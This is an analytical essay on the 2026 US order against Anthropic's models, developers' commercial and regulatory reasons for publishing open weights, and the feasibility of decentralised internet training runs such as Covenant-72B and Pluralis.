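GLM-5.2 is the model most likely to have gained from the order. It became available through Z.AI's API on June 16, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Its daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month, though growth measured from a first day's traffic is hard to interpret. The number of customers grew much faster than their usage, which we would expect if companies were testing a backup, but also if they were just curious about a cheap new model.

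Fable 5's return is ambiguous too. Vercel found that the model's daily volume went back almost exactly to the level before the ban, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. This doesn't show how many of the original teams left for good, because Vercel doesn't give the number of teams. The share of new teams could be high just because teams had only four days to try Fable 5 in June and had all of July to try it after its return. Suppose 100 teams used it in June. If 1,000 used it in July, then 900 would be new even if all 100 original teams came back. If only 200 used it in July, at most 20 of the original teams came back.

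Customers who left Anthropic for an open-weight model may still have depended on a service that could be switched off. Vercel's open-weight shares count only four Chinese developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. A customer who moved to one of them through the gateway still relied on a company's servers, though the US government would find that company harder to command. Gateways don't record what people run on their own machines, so these figures could miss some of the moves that matter most to the backfire argument.

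Other measures also show a trend that began before June. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a similar service, Chinese open models went from a small fraction of use in March to more than half by the summer. Paying customers moved more slowly. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share paying for services that give access to open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026).

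Some companies became more nervous. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among Anthropic's cybersecurity customers, and Digital Today describes businesses reconsidering their dependence on closed models. A sensible company might continue to use Anthropic and keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, which would give it most of the protection of switching without the loss of quality. Such backups would still weaken future shutdown orders, since customers could switch within hours, but they would barely show in the usage figures until another order came.

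### What foreign governments did

Foreign governments had particular reason to worry because the order targeted their citizens. The EU had obtained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Nolan (2026) collected reactions from European politicians in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Many of them called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own countries' control. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia.

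No government is known to have replaced Anthropic with an open-weight or decentralised system because of the order. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company that the same department could have restricted. The European Commission published its plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity on June 3, before the order.

Sovereign AI is also a poor example of the displacement that the backfire argument predicts. If a European model ran on European servers, the power to switch it off would pass from Washington to a European government. Open weights could help countries gain that power, since a government can run a downloaded Chinese model in its own data centres. This might weaken American policy without making AI in general any harder to govern.

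### What developers did

No developer is known to have cited the June order as its reason for publishing a model's weights instead of hosting it, or for moving to a decentralised network. Z.AI came closest when it released GLM-5.2 and said that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". But Z.AI was already publishing its models' weights, so the order gave it a sales argument for an existing practice. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes several open-weight coding models that appeared that week and says that two of the releases were already under way when the order came.

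The lack of announcements is weaker evidence than it looks. A small developer that decided in June to release its next model with open weights might not do so for months, and would not need to explain why. The calculation about hosting income suggested that small developers were the most likely to switch to open weights, and they also attract the least attention.

The large companies bargained, as that calculation would predict. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and it asked for binding rules that applied equally to every leading developer. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Both companies kept their weights private,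 and by the end of June the government had more influence over their releases than it had at the start of the month.

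## Why do developers publish model weights, and what part do rules play?

Developers were publishing the weights of language models before any government had strict rules for them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 in July 2023, a year before the EU AI Act came into force. So regulation can't have started the practice, but it could still affect who publishes weights now and how capable a model they are willing to release.

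Developers give many other reasons, most of them commercial. Their statements are not fully reliable, because a company trying to escape a regulator would not want to admit it. Readers can check them against what each company sells and when it changed its position.

### Free models help to sell other things

Nvidia would have a commercial reason to publish model weights even without AI laws, because it makes most of the chips used for advanced AI and gains when more organisations run their own models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, partly to keep developers on its hardware. Nvidia describes its open models as a way to "grow ecosystems" and give businesses more control. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that advanced open models stimulate demand across the technology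 supply chain, according to Digitimes. Bill Wong, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told The Daily Upside that customers who pay nothing for a model have more money for hardware.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to draw customers to its cloud computing business, whose AI revenue helps to justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Anyone who downloads Qwen can run it anywhere, but a business that likes the model may well rent servers from Alibaba.

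Smaller developers tend to sell services around their models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) lists adapting a model for a particular customer, hosting it, and building agents that carry out tasks inside a company. Investors have put far less money into these businesses than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

When the French company Mistral published its first model in September 2023, it said that open models could offer an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. But it kept its best model private in February 2024, months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and published the successor that July for research use. It kept another strong model private in May 2025, then released Mistral Large 3 under a permissive licence that December. The Act's duties for model developers began in August 2025, so they might have influenced the last of these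 decisions, but they can't explain why Mistral went back and forth before then. A company that sells both hosted models and help with running downloaded ones has commercial reasons to publish some models and keep others private.

Even people who put AI agents on blockchains, where the agents may be impossible to shut down, usually do it for money, or, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) puts it, "for a mundane reason: to earn".

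### Winning users and recruiting engineers

Meta makes most of its money from advertising. According to Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to models. By July 2025 he was saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it published because of safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a hosted model, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. That August Meta promised to publish the weights of its most advanced model, and in October it released Muse Spark Open.

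Regulation doesn't explain Meta's move to a hosted model. No federal law then required Meta to have its models tested, and California's SB 53 applies to large developers whether or not they publish their weights. Its return to open weights is harder to judge, because it came within a week of reports that the White House would not test open models. The exemption may have made the decision easier.

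But Zuckerberg's argument in August was mainly about foreign competition. Chinese companies had released several strong open-weight models that summer. He opposed restricting them and wanted American open models to be the best in the world, which he said would require "removing the hurdles" they faced (Fortune, 2026). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he also presented wide access as a way to stop a few institutions from controlling superintelligence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) likewise refers to people's freedom to run advanced models at home. However, the licence has limited commercial terms, so Meta has kept some chance of charging for the model.

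OpenAI returned to open weights partly because of Chinese competition. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman told CNBC that month that the decision was partly a response to the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open models. OpenAI also said it wanted to reach organisations that lacked the money or flexibility to use hosted models.

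Two days after releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model only. OpenAI could then compete with DeepSeek for developers while still charging for its best product. A rule that made hosting slightly more expensive probably wouldn't have persuaded it to release GPT-5's weights too.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought keeping a model private gave only a temporary advantage, because competitors would catch up, and that his company's real strength was its team. He said engineers took pride in seeing others build on their work, so publishing it earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people.

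Reputation also mattered at Moonshot, another Chinese start-up. After it published Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its engineers wrote that a hosted model from Moonshot would have received far less attention. Outsiders also adapted K2 to run on other hardware within a day or so, which Moonshot didn't have the staff to do itself.

### Did American pressure lead Chinese labs to publish?

The most plausible example of government pressure leading developers to publish weights comes from China. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. A lab without enough chips has to turn customers away, but if it publishes its weights, companies with more hardware can serve those customers.

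An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a lab's decision. Suppose customers would pay a lab $100 million a year for answers from its model, but it has only enough chips to earn $20 million. If it publishes the weights, competition from other hosts cuts prices by a quarter. The lab's own sales fall to $15 million, but other hosts can now serve the customers it was turning away, who would pay $60 million at the lower price. If those hosts pay the lab a fifth of that revenue, it earns $12 million from them and $27 million in total, compared with $20 million if it doesn't publish.

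If there were enough chips for everyone, the same lab would earn $100 million by keeping the model private and $75 million by publishing it. A chip shortage could therefore be the whole reason for its decision to publish. A developer can also publish a model and still host it. The earlier calculation about hosting income treated these as alternatives, so it overstated the cost of publishing.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this account fairly well. The company announced the model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put K3 about three points behind the best hosted model on its index. The licence lets people download, run and modify K3, but high-revenue companies that want to sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.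 Moonshot can therefore earn money from K3 even when it runs on other companies' chips. Sharma writes that revenue from Moonshot's own paid service has reportedly tripled since K3's release.

Moonshot seems to be short of chips. UDN's *彭博：美擬豁免開放權重AI模型安全測試 陸企大模型也適用* cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot has access through Alibaba to about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which provide much of Kimi's computing power. A single training run at a leading American company can use several times as many.

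People disagree about how much the American controls caused this shortage. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of getting access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he was right, the controls limited Moonshot's hardware less than intended. He also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. A Moonshot executive had already denied similar claims about its training. According to ComplexDiscovery, some researchers doubted that Moonshot had time to copy Fable 5 on the alleged scale, because the model became available to the public only five weeks before K3 appeared.

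DeepSeek fits the account less well. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host a model without paying, so when other companies ran R1 on their own chips, DeepSeek gained users but no fees. In the 36Kr interview, Liang said that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money, but he didn't give the ban as a reason for publishing and talked about talent and respect instead. No Chinese lab is known to have named chip controls as its reason, though a lab might prefer not to, since admitting to a shortage could put off customers and encourage Washington to tighten the controls.

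Chip controls could also encourage publication by giving China a reason to build its own chips. A widely used model gives chipmakers something to design for. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's V4 model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. But they had presumably received V4 before its release, and DeepSeek could have given it to them without publishing it.

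Alibaba's history is a useful check on the shortage theory because Alibaba has far more computing power than Moonshot. Ferrari (2026) explains in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that Alibaba kept its flagship Max models private from late 2025 while publishing smaller ones. The theory predicts this for a company with plenty of servers. But on July 19, 2026, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and said it would publish the weights. US chip controls were not new by then, so something else probably changed Alibaba's mind.

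The Chinese government might have prompted the decision to publish the weights. In a speech on July 17, which Ferrari describes, President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and promised to help developing countries use it. The day before, 29 countries had founded an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Sharma compares the strategy to China's earlier export of cheap telecoms equipment, which left many countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. In her view, the free model brings in customers for Chinese chips, cloud services and training.

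However, Xi's speech came only a day after Moonshot announced K3, so Alibaba may have been responding to a domestic rival instead. State support isn't unconditional either, as Beijing is reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced weights. And DeepSeek had been publishing its models since 2023, well before the speech.

Bans on Chinese services could also make publishing more attractive to Chinese labs. Ferrari points out that Western governments have mostly acted against hosted versions of Chinese models. In 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. A European company can avoid these problems by running the weights on its own servers, where no data goes to China. Publishing therefore lets a Chinese lab reach customers who can't or won't use its service.

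DeepSeek released R1 before these bans, so the bans didn't cause that release, but labs that published later could have learnt from them. American companies' refusal to serve China probably matters less. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in July 2024, those developers needed a replacement, but a hosted Chinese model would have worked as well as a downloaded one.

Chip controls may have encouraged Moonshot to publish K3, and app bans probably make foreign customers more interested in Chinese weights. Neither explains why developers in general publish weights, since Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did so without facing either pressure. Chip controls are also a poor analogy for safety rules, because they make chips scarce but don't require developers to test anything. Publishing therefore doesn't help a lab avoid any duty under them.

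### Exemptions that reward publication

A law can reward publication directly by exempting published weights, much as crypto law rewarded firms for becoming decentralised.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. If a developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to provide the documentation or the information for businesses, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

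This relief doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which normally means those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The licence also has to be open, and under the Commission's guidelines it doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes large users get separate permission. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify, however much computation the models took. The relief saves developers of smaller models some paperwork, which is unlikely to persuade a company with a valuable hosted service to publish its weights.

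The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted published weights. Officials reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing outweighed the risks at the time. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. A company could therefore have avoided the controls by publishing its model, or by waiting for someone else to publish a more powerful one.

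The government dropped the rule that May, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so nobody had time to respond to this incentive. But American export law already leaves most published technology outside its scope, so the Commerce Department probably couldn't have used the same powers against Fable 5 if Anthropic had already published the weights. A developer that fears a sudden order may value that protection more than relief from paperwork.

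The White House created another exemption in August 2026, in a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. During a review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed records of who uses it. Fortune (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The administration has not published the framework.

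Officials told American companies in a closed meeting on August 4 that the exemption included Chinese models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that, on the same day, officials told the industry they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

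Several experts thought the exemption favoured Chinese companies. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed to the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, expected the exemption to help Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer replied that a voluntary scheme was never going to be the right way to deal with those developers. Chinese companies have little reason to volunteer for American tests, so including them in the scheme might not have changed much.

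The exemption gives American developers only a weak reason to publish. In the earlier calculation, the small firm earns $20 million a year and publishing would cost it $5 million. A 30-day review would cost it about $1.6 million, even if the review stopped all its hosting income for a month. For the large firm, which earns $100 million a year, publishing would cost $85 million and the review about $8.2 million. Neither firm would publish to avoid the review, and the actual cost of the delay would be lower because they could keep selling their older models. The exemption would matter more if reviews became compulsory or could end in a refusal.

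### Rules that discourage publication

California's SB 1047 would have pushed developers in the opposite direction. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed to be able to shut it down completely.

No developer can shut down every copy of a model once it has published the weights, so a duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on publishing these models. The bill's supporters amended the duty to cover only copies that the developer controlled. Even so, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that a required "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models.

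Publishing would still have carried some risk for developers after other people's copies were excluded from the shutdown duty. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that their models, including many modified versions, did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and improve its safeguards after release, but one that publishes the weights has to get the safeguards right the first time, even though others may be able to remove them cheaply. A cautious company might therefore have kept its model private even though the bill didn't require it to.

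Among opponents of SB 1047, Dean Ball feared that strict rules would drive AI development out of sight, while many open-source developers feared that the bill would stop companies from publishing model weights. Both could have happened, because a large company with a reputation and money to lose would probably react differently from an anonymous group. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither prediction could be tested. The veto doesn't prove that he agreed with either group, since his main stated objection was that the bill singled out large models regardless of how risky their uses were.

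European rules have already led to less publication in at least one case. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for those models then denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. The dispute was mainly about whether data protection law let Meta train on Europeans' posts, rather than about the AI Act. Meta may also have been trying to pressure regulators.

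A rule's effect on publication depends on what triggers the duty. Rules on operating a service favour publication because they burden hosts more than developers who publish, so in the earlier calculation they reduce H, the income from hosting. Rules on release reduce O, the income from publishing, because they hold the developer responsible for copies that it can't repair or withdraw. Exemptions can reverse these effects, which is how a White House framework for testing models before release became a slight reason to publish them.

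| Rule | What it requires | Likely effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | The host must cut off foreign users | Encourages it |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Voluntary review before release, for closed models only | Encourages it slightly |
| EU AI Act, smaller models | Less documentation under an open-source licence | Encourages it slightly |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Managing serious risks, with no open-source relief | Discourages it somewhat |
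| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Ability to shut down the developer's own copies, and reasonable care over many modified versions | Would have discouraged it |

### The July 2026 letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged American policymakers not to rush into restricting open models. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day. Microsoft's copy has a later list of signatories that also includes Amazon and Mistral. By September, Sharma put the total at more than 230, though Anthropic did not sign.

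The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed capable models too, and closed models could fail in ways outsiders would not notice. They warned that premature restrictions could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

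That warning is about which countries' models people use. If American companies published fewer models, people would download more from China or Europe, and Washington would have less influence over how developers tested them. This would be harder to control than a hosting company moving abroad, because a government can more easily order local businesses not to use a foreign service than find every downloaded copy of a model. The letter makes no argument about decentralised networks, although Prime Intellect and Venice signed it.

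Many of the letter's signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish models, and venture capital firms invest in start-ups that want cheaper AI. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both earn much more from hosted models than from open ones. But signing required little of them and did not commit either company to publishing its best models.

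Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. According to ComplexDiscovery, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but disagreed that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of American models, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because cheap open models compete with its own. Testing open and closed models equally would remove the advantage that the White House exemption gives to publishing, but it could deter some developers from publishing if a model had to pass before release.

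The signatories gave no example of an American company that had moved or stopped publishing because of restrictions. Brookings similarly predicts that the United States would lose leadership to other countries if its rules penalised open weights. This could happen, but Chinese labs have produced the strongest open-weight models since 2025 without any such rules in force in the United States. The leading American companies could charge for their best models, which gave them a reason other than regulation to keep those models private.

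Ferrari blames private contracts for part of the gap. American companies' terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. Western open-weight developers mostly obey these terms, while Chinese labs that break them face little effective enforcement. In July 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines released what was then the strongest Western open-weight model, and disclosed that some of the model's training had drawn on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

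## Can advanced AI be trained and run without large data centres?

Llama, Qwen and Kimi K3 were all trained in ordinary data centres. Their developers gave up control of the published copies, but training each new version still required many chips in buildings that a government could find. A developer that wanted to escape regulation altogether would have to train its models outside such data centres.

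By late 2026, people could run and modestly improve good models on scattered machines, but no public project had used such machines to train a model from scratch that came close to the leading ones.

### Why training needs fast connections

To train a large model, a developer usually puts copies of it on many groups of chips and gives each group different data. After processing some data, each group calculates a gradient, a list of small changes, one for every weight. The groups average their gradients and all make the same changes, so their copies stay identical. If the model has 10 billion weights, every group has to send and receive 10 billion numbers at each step, and there can be hundreds of thousands of steps. Chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

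Data centres connect their servers with special cables. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed between servers at tens of gigabytes per second, while volunteers' internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second. The volunteers' connections are therefore roughly a thousand times slower.

Keeping every chip in step also means one failure stops them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could swap in a spare chip and carry on, but a project that relies on volunteers has to expect machines to leave without warning.

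Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a calculation of how large a model this simple method could train on home internet. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, assumed an upload speed of 60 megabits per second and allowed ten minutes for each exchange. A machine has to both send and receive, which halves the time for each, and every number takes up 32 bits:

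60 million bits per second × 600 seconds ÷ 2 ÷ 32 ≈ 560 million weights

Epoch rounds this to 600 million weights, which is small by current standards. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion. At the same speed, each exchange for a model that size would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

### How developers reduce the traffic

One solution is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy for many steps before contacting the others. It then sends only the overall change in its weights. In the simplest version, the sites update the shared model like this:

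new weights = old weights − average of (old weights − each site's weights)

If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites independently move it to 0.90 and 0.98, the average reduction is 0.06, so the new shared weight is 0.94. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of earlier changes forward. The DiLoCo paper found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

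But the copies diverge in the meantime, and the more sites there are, the more this lowers the model's quality. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the compute. Epoch roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Developers can also shrink each update. Covenant AI, the company that left Bittensor in April 2026, had its contributors send only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of 32 bits for every number in the block:

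(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The update was therefore 146 times smaller. Each machine saved what it had left out and added it to later updates, so most of that information arrived eventually.

Both of these methods require every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis instead splits the model between machines. Each machine holds a few layers, processes the data it receives and passes on the results, compressed about 100-fold. Larger models suit this design better, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for one another.

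These methods are also useful to companies with large data centres. Kryś and colleagues expected such companies to adopt any technique that gave them an advantage, and Google has developed one of them further. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated failures among 2.4 million chips. A conventional run that could drop its broken parts did useful work 40% of the time. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was also used to train a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions. The connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 30 times as much as Epoch's home connection. A central program merged the results, so one organisation was in charge of the training even though it was distributed.

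### Why Epoch expected no catch-up this decade

Epoch concluded in December 2025 that the internet would allow much larger decentralised runs than anyone had tried. But Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Even if it were fast and reliable enough, someone would still have to gather enough chips.

The largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest ordinary ones, such as xAI's Grok 4 run. The most powerful active decentralised network, Covenant's, had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data centre.

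Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would take

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

to close. Epoch's own figure was five and a half years, which would be the middle of 2031.

To judge whether the growth could last, Epoch looked at other projects that had pooled strangers' computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest of its kind. Running at its peak for 100 days, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have roughly $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But miners bought their equipment because Bitcoin pays them, and a training network would have to offer a comparable reward.

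On this basis, Epoch thought that decentralised runs might eventually use 50 to 5,000 times more compute, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. The second estimate doesn't follow from the first, because at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. The frontier would grow almost 100-fold in that time, so decentralised runs would still be about 20 times smaller than frontier runs, even if they had attracted as much investment as Bitcoin.

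### What the 2026 runs added

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. The 2026 run produced a model with 72 billion weights, also called Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and about 17 contributed to each round on average. They trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which kept their chips busy 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82%.

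Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by the similarly sized version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, called the result "a long way from the frontier" and estimated that the training run used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such projects, but the comparison with Llama 2 comes from the Covenant project itself.

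Each participant needed more than a gaming computer: at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rent for about $50 an hour in total, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*. Participants probably had unusually fast internet connections too. Each update was about 2 gigabytes after compression, and every participant had to download up to 20. At the paper's stated limit of 500 megabits per second, this would take more than ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The numbers roughly fit if the limit applied to each of the eight chips, but then a participant would need about 4 gigabits per second.

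The same paper suggests that Epoch overestimated the network's power. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens of text in a round, and a round took 1,270 seconds. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so the useful throughput was

6 × 72 billion × 11.8 million × 16.9 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Epoch's figure was 9 × 10^17, about 13 times higher, and may have counted what the chips could do in theory. Using the lower figure, the network had about 1/4,000 of a frontier site's throughput rather than 1/300. Counting chips gives a similar ratio. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts 550,000 accelerators in the Colossus 2 data centre, about 3,400 times as many as Covenant's participants had.

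This table compares the main training runs carried out over the internet. The compute figures are based on six operations per weight per token, except the figure for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10bn | 1tn | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40bn | 1.2tn | 2.9 × 10^23 |
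| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72bn | 1.1tn | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6bn | 500bn | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 2026 | 100bn | 1.1bn | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | 13bn | 62.4bn | 4.9 × 10^21 |

Orion-100B has the most weights but used the least compute, because Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money. The run showed that 48 separate chips could jointly hold and train a model of that size, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. But at its average of 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed about four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on.

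Pluralis-13B, which Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes as a systems test, was also far smaller than Covenant's run in total compute.

If decentralised training had kept growing 20-fold a year, someone would have finished a run of about 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. The largest run in the table is about 20 times smaller. Covenant had started that run before Epoch's forecast, on September 12, 2025 (Templar's *checkpoint one* announced the first results), and Epoch had already counted the network. A bigger run may be under way unannounced. Judging from the known runs, though, growth seems to have slowed, and there is no sign that the gap is closing faster than Epoch expected.

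In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a model with a trillion weights on the part of Bittensor that Covenant left behind. In August, a 70-day competition there produced a model with 10 billion weights, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. So the network kept running after its main developers left, but that model was much smaller than the one they had trained.

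### Did these runs have an operator?

A distributed network helps someone escape regulation only if no company can stop it. Pluralis advertised its 8-billion-parameter training run as open to anyone, and 330 outside machines took part over 40 days. But Avraham and colleagues, who work for Pluralis, acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed the company's own machines.

Pluralis supplied about 44 of the roughly 105 machines working at any time and ran the whole first and last stages of the model. Only its machines were allowed to average the updates, because a volunteer who left partway through would have spoiled the result for everyone. A central server decided who could join, checked that they were running unmodified software, and issued passes that expired unless the company renewed them. A court could therefore have ended the run by ordering Pluralis to stop.

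No volunteer held all the weights, but the company had machines at every stage and regularly saved copies of the model's state. This run therefore did not fulfil Galaxy's hope that nobody could withdraw such a model. The newer 13-billion-weight test, however, moved more of the work of passing data between stages from central machines to the participants.

Covenant's run was more open, but participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts with Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator chose whose work to use. Macrocosmos rented all 48 of Orion's chips from several providers. These projects could probably replace a storage company or a validator, but doing so in the middle of a run, under legal pressure, would be harder, and nobody has tried it.

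The number of people who want to join matters too. Pluralis turned away 99.98% of requests, mostly because it allowed only 60 outside machines at once. That percentage overstates demand because a few clients sent thousands of requests each. Only 612 distinct internet addresses tried to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them at least once. A network would need vastly more machines than that to approach the frontier.

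### Improving somebody else's model

Scattered machines are better suited to post-training, in which a developer improves a model that already works. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Each machine can make its own attempts and send back only the text, so most of the work needs little communication between machines.

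Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. It started with QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained and published. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they weren't sure that decentralisation was the cause. Although Prime Intellect's purpose is decentralised training, it trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally, apparently because one cluster was more practical.

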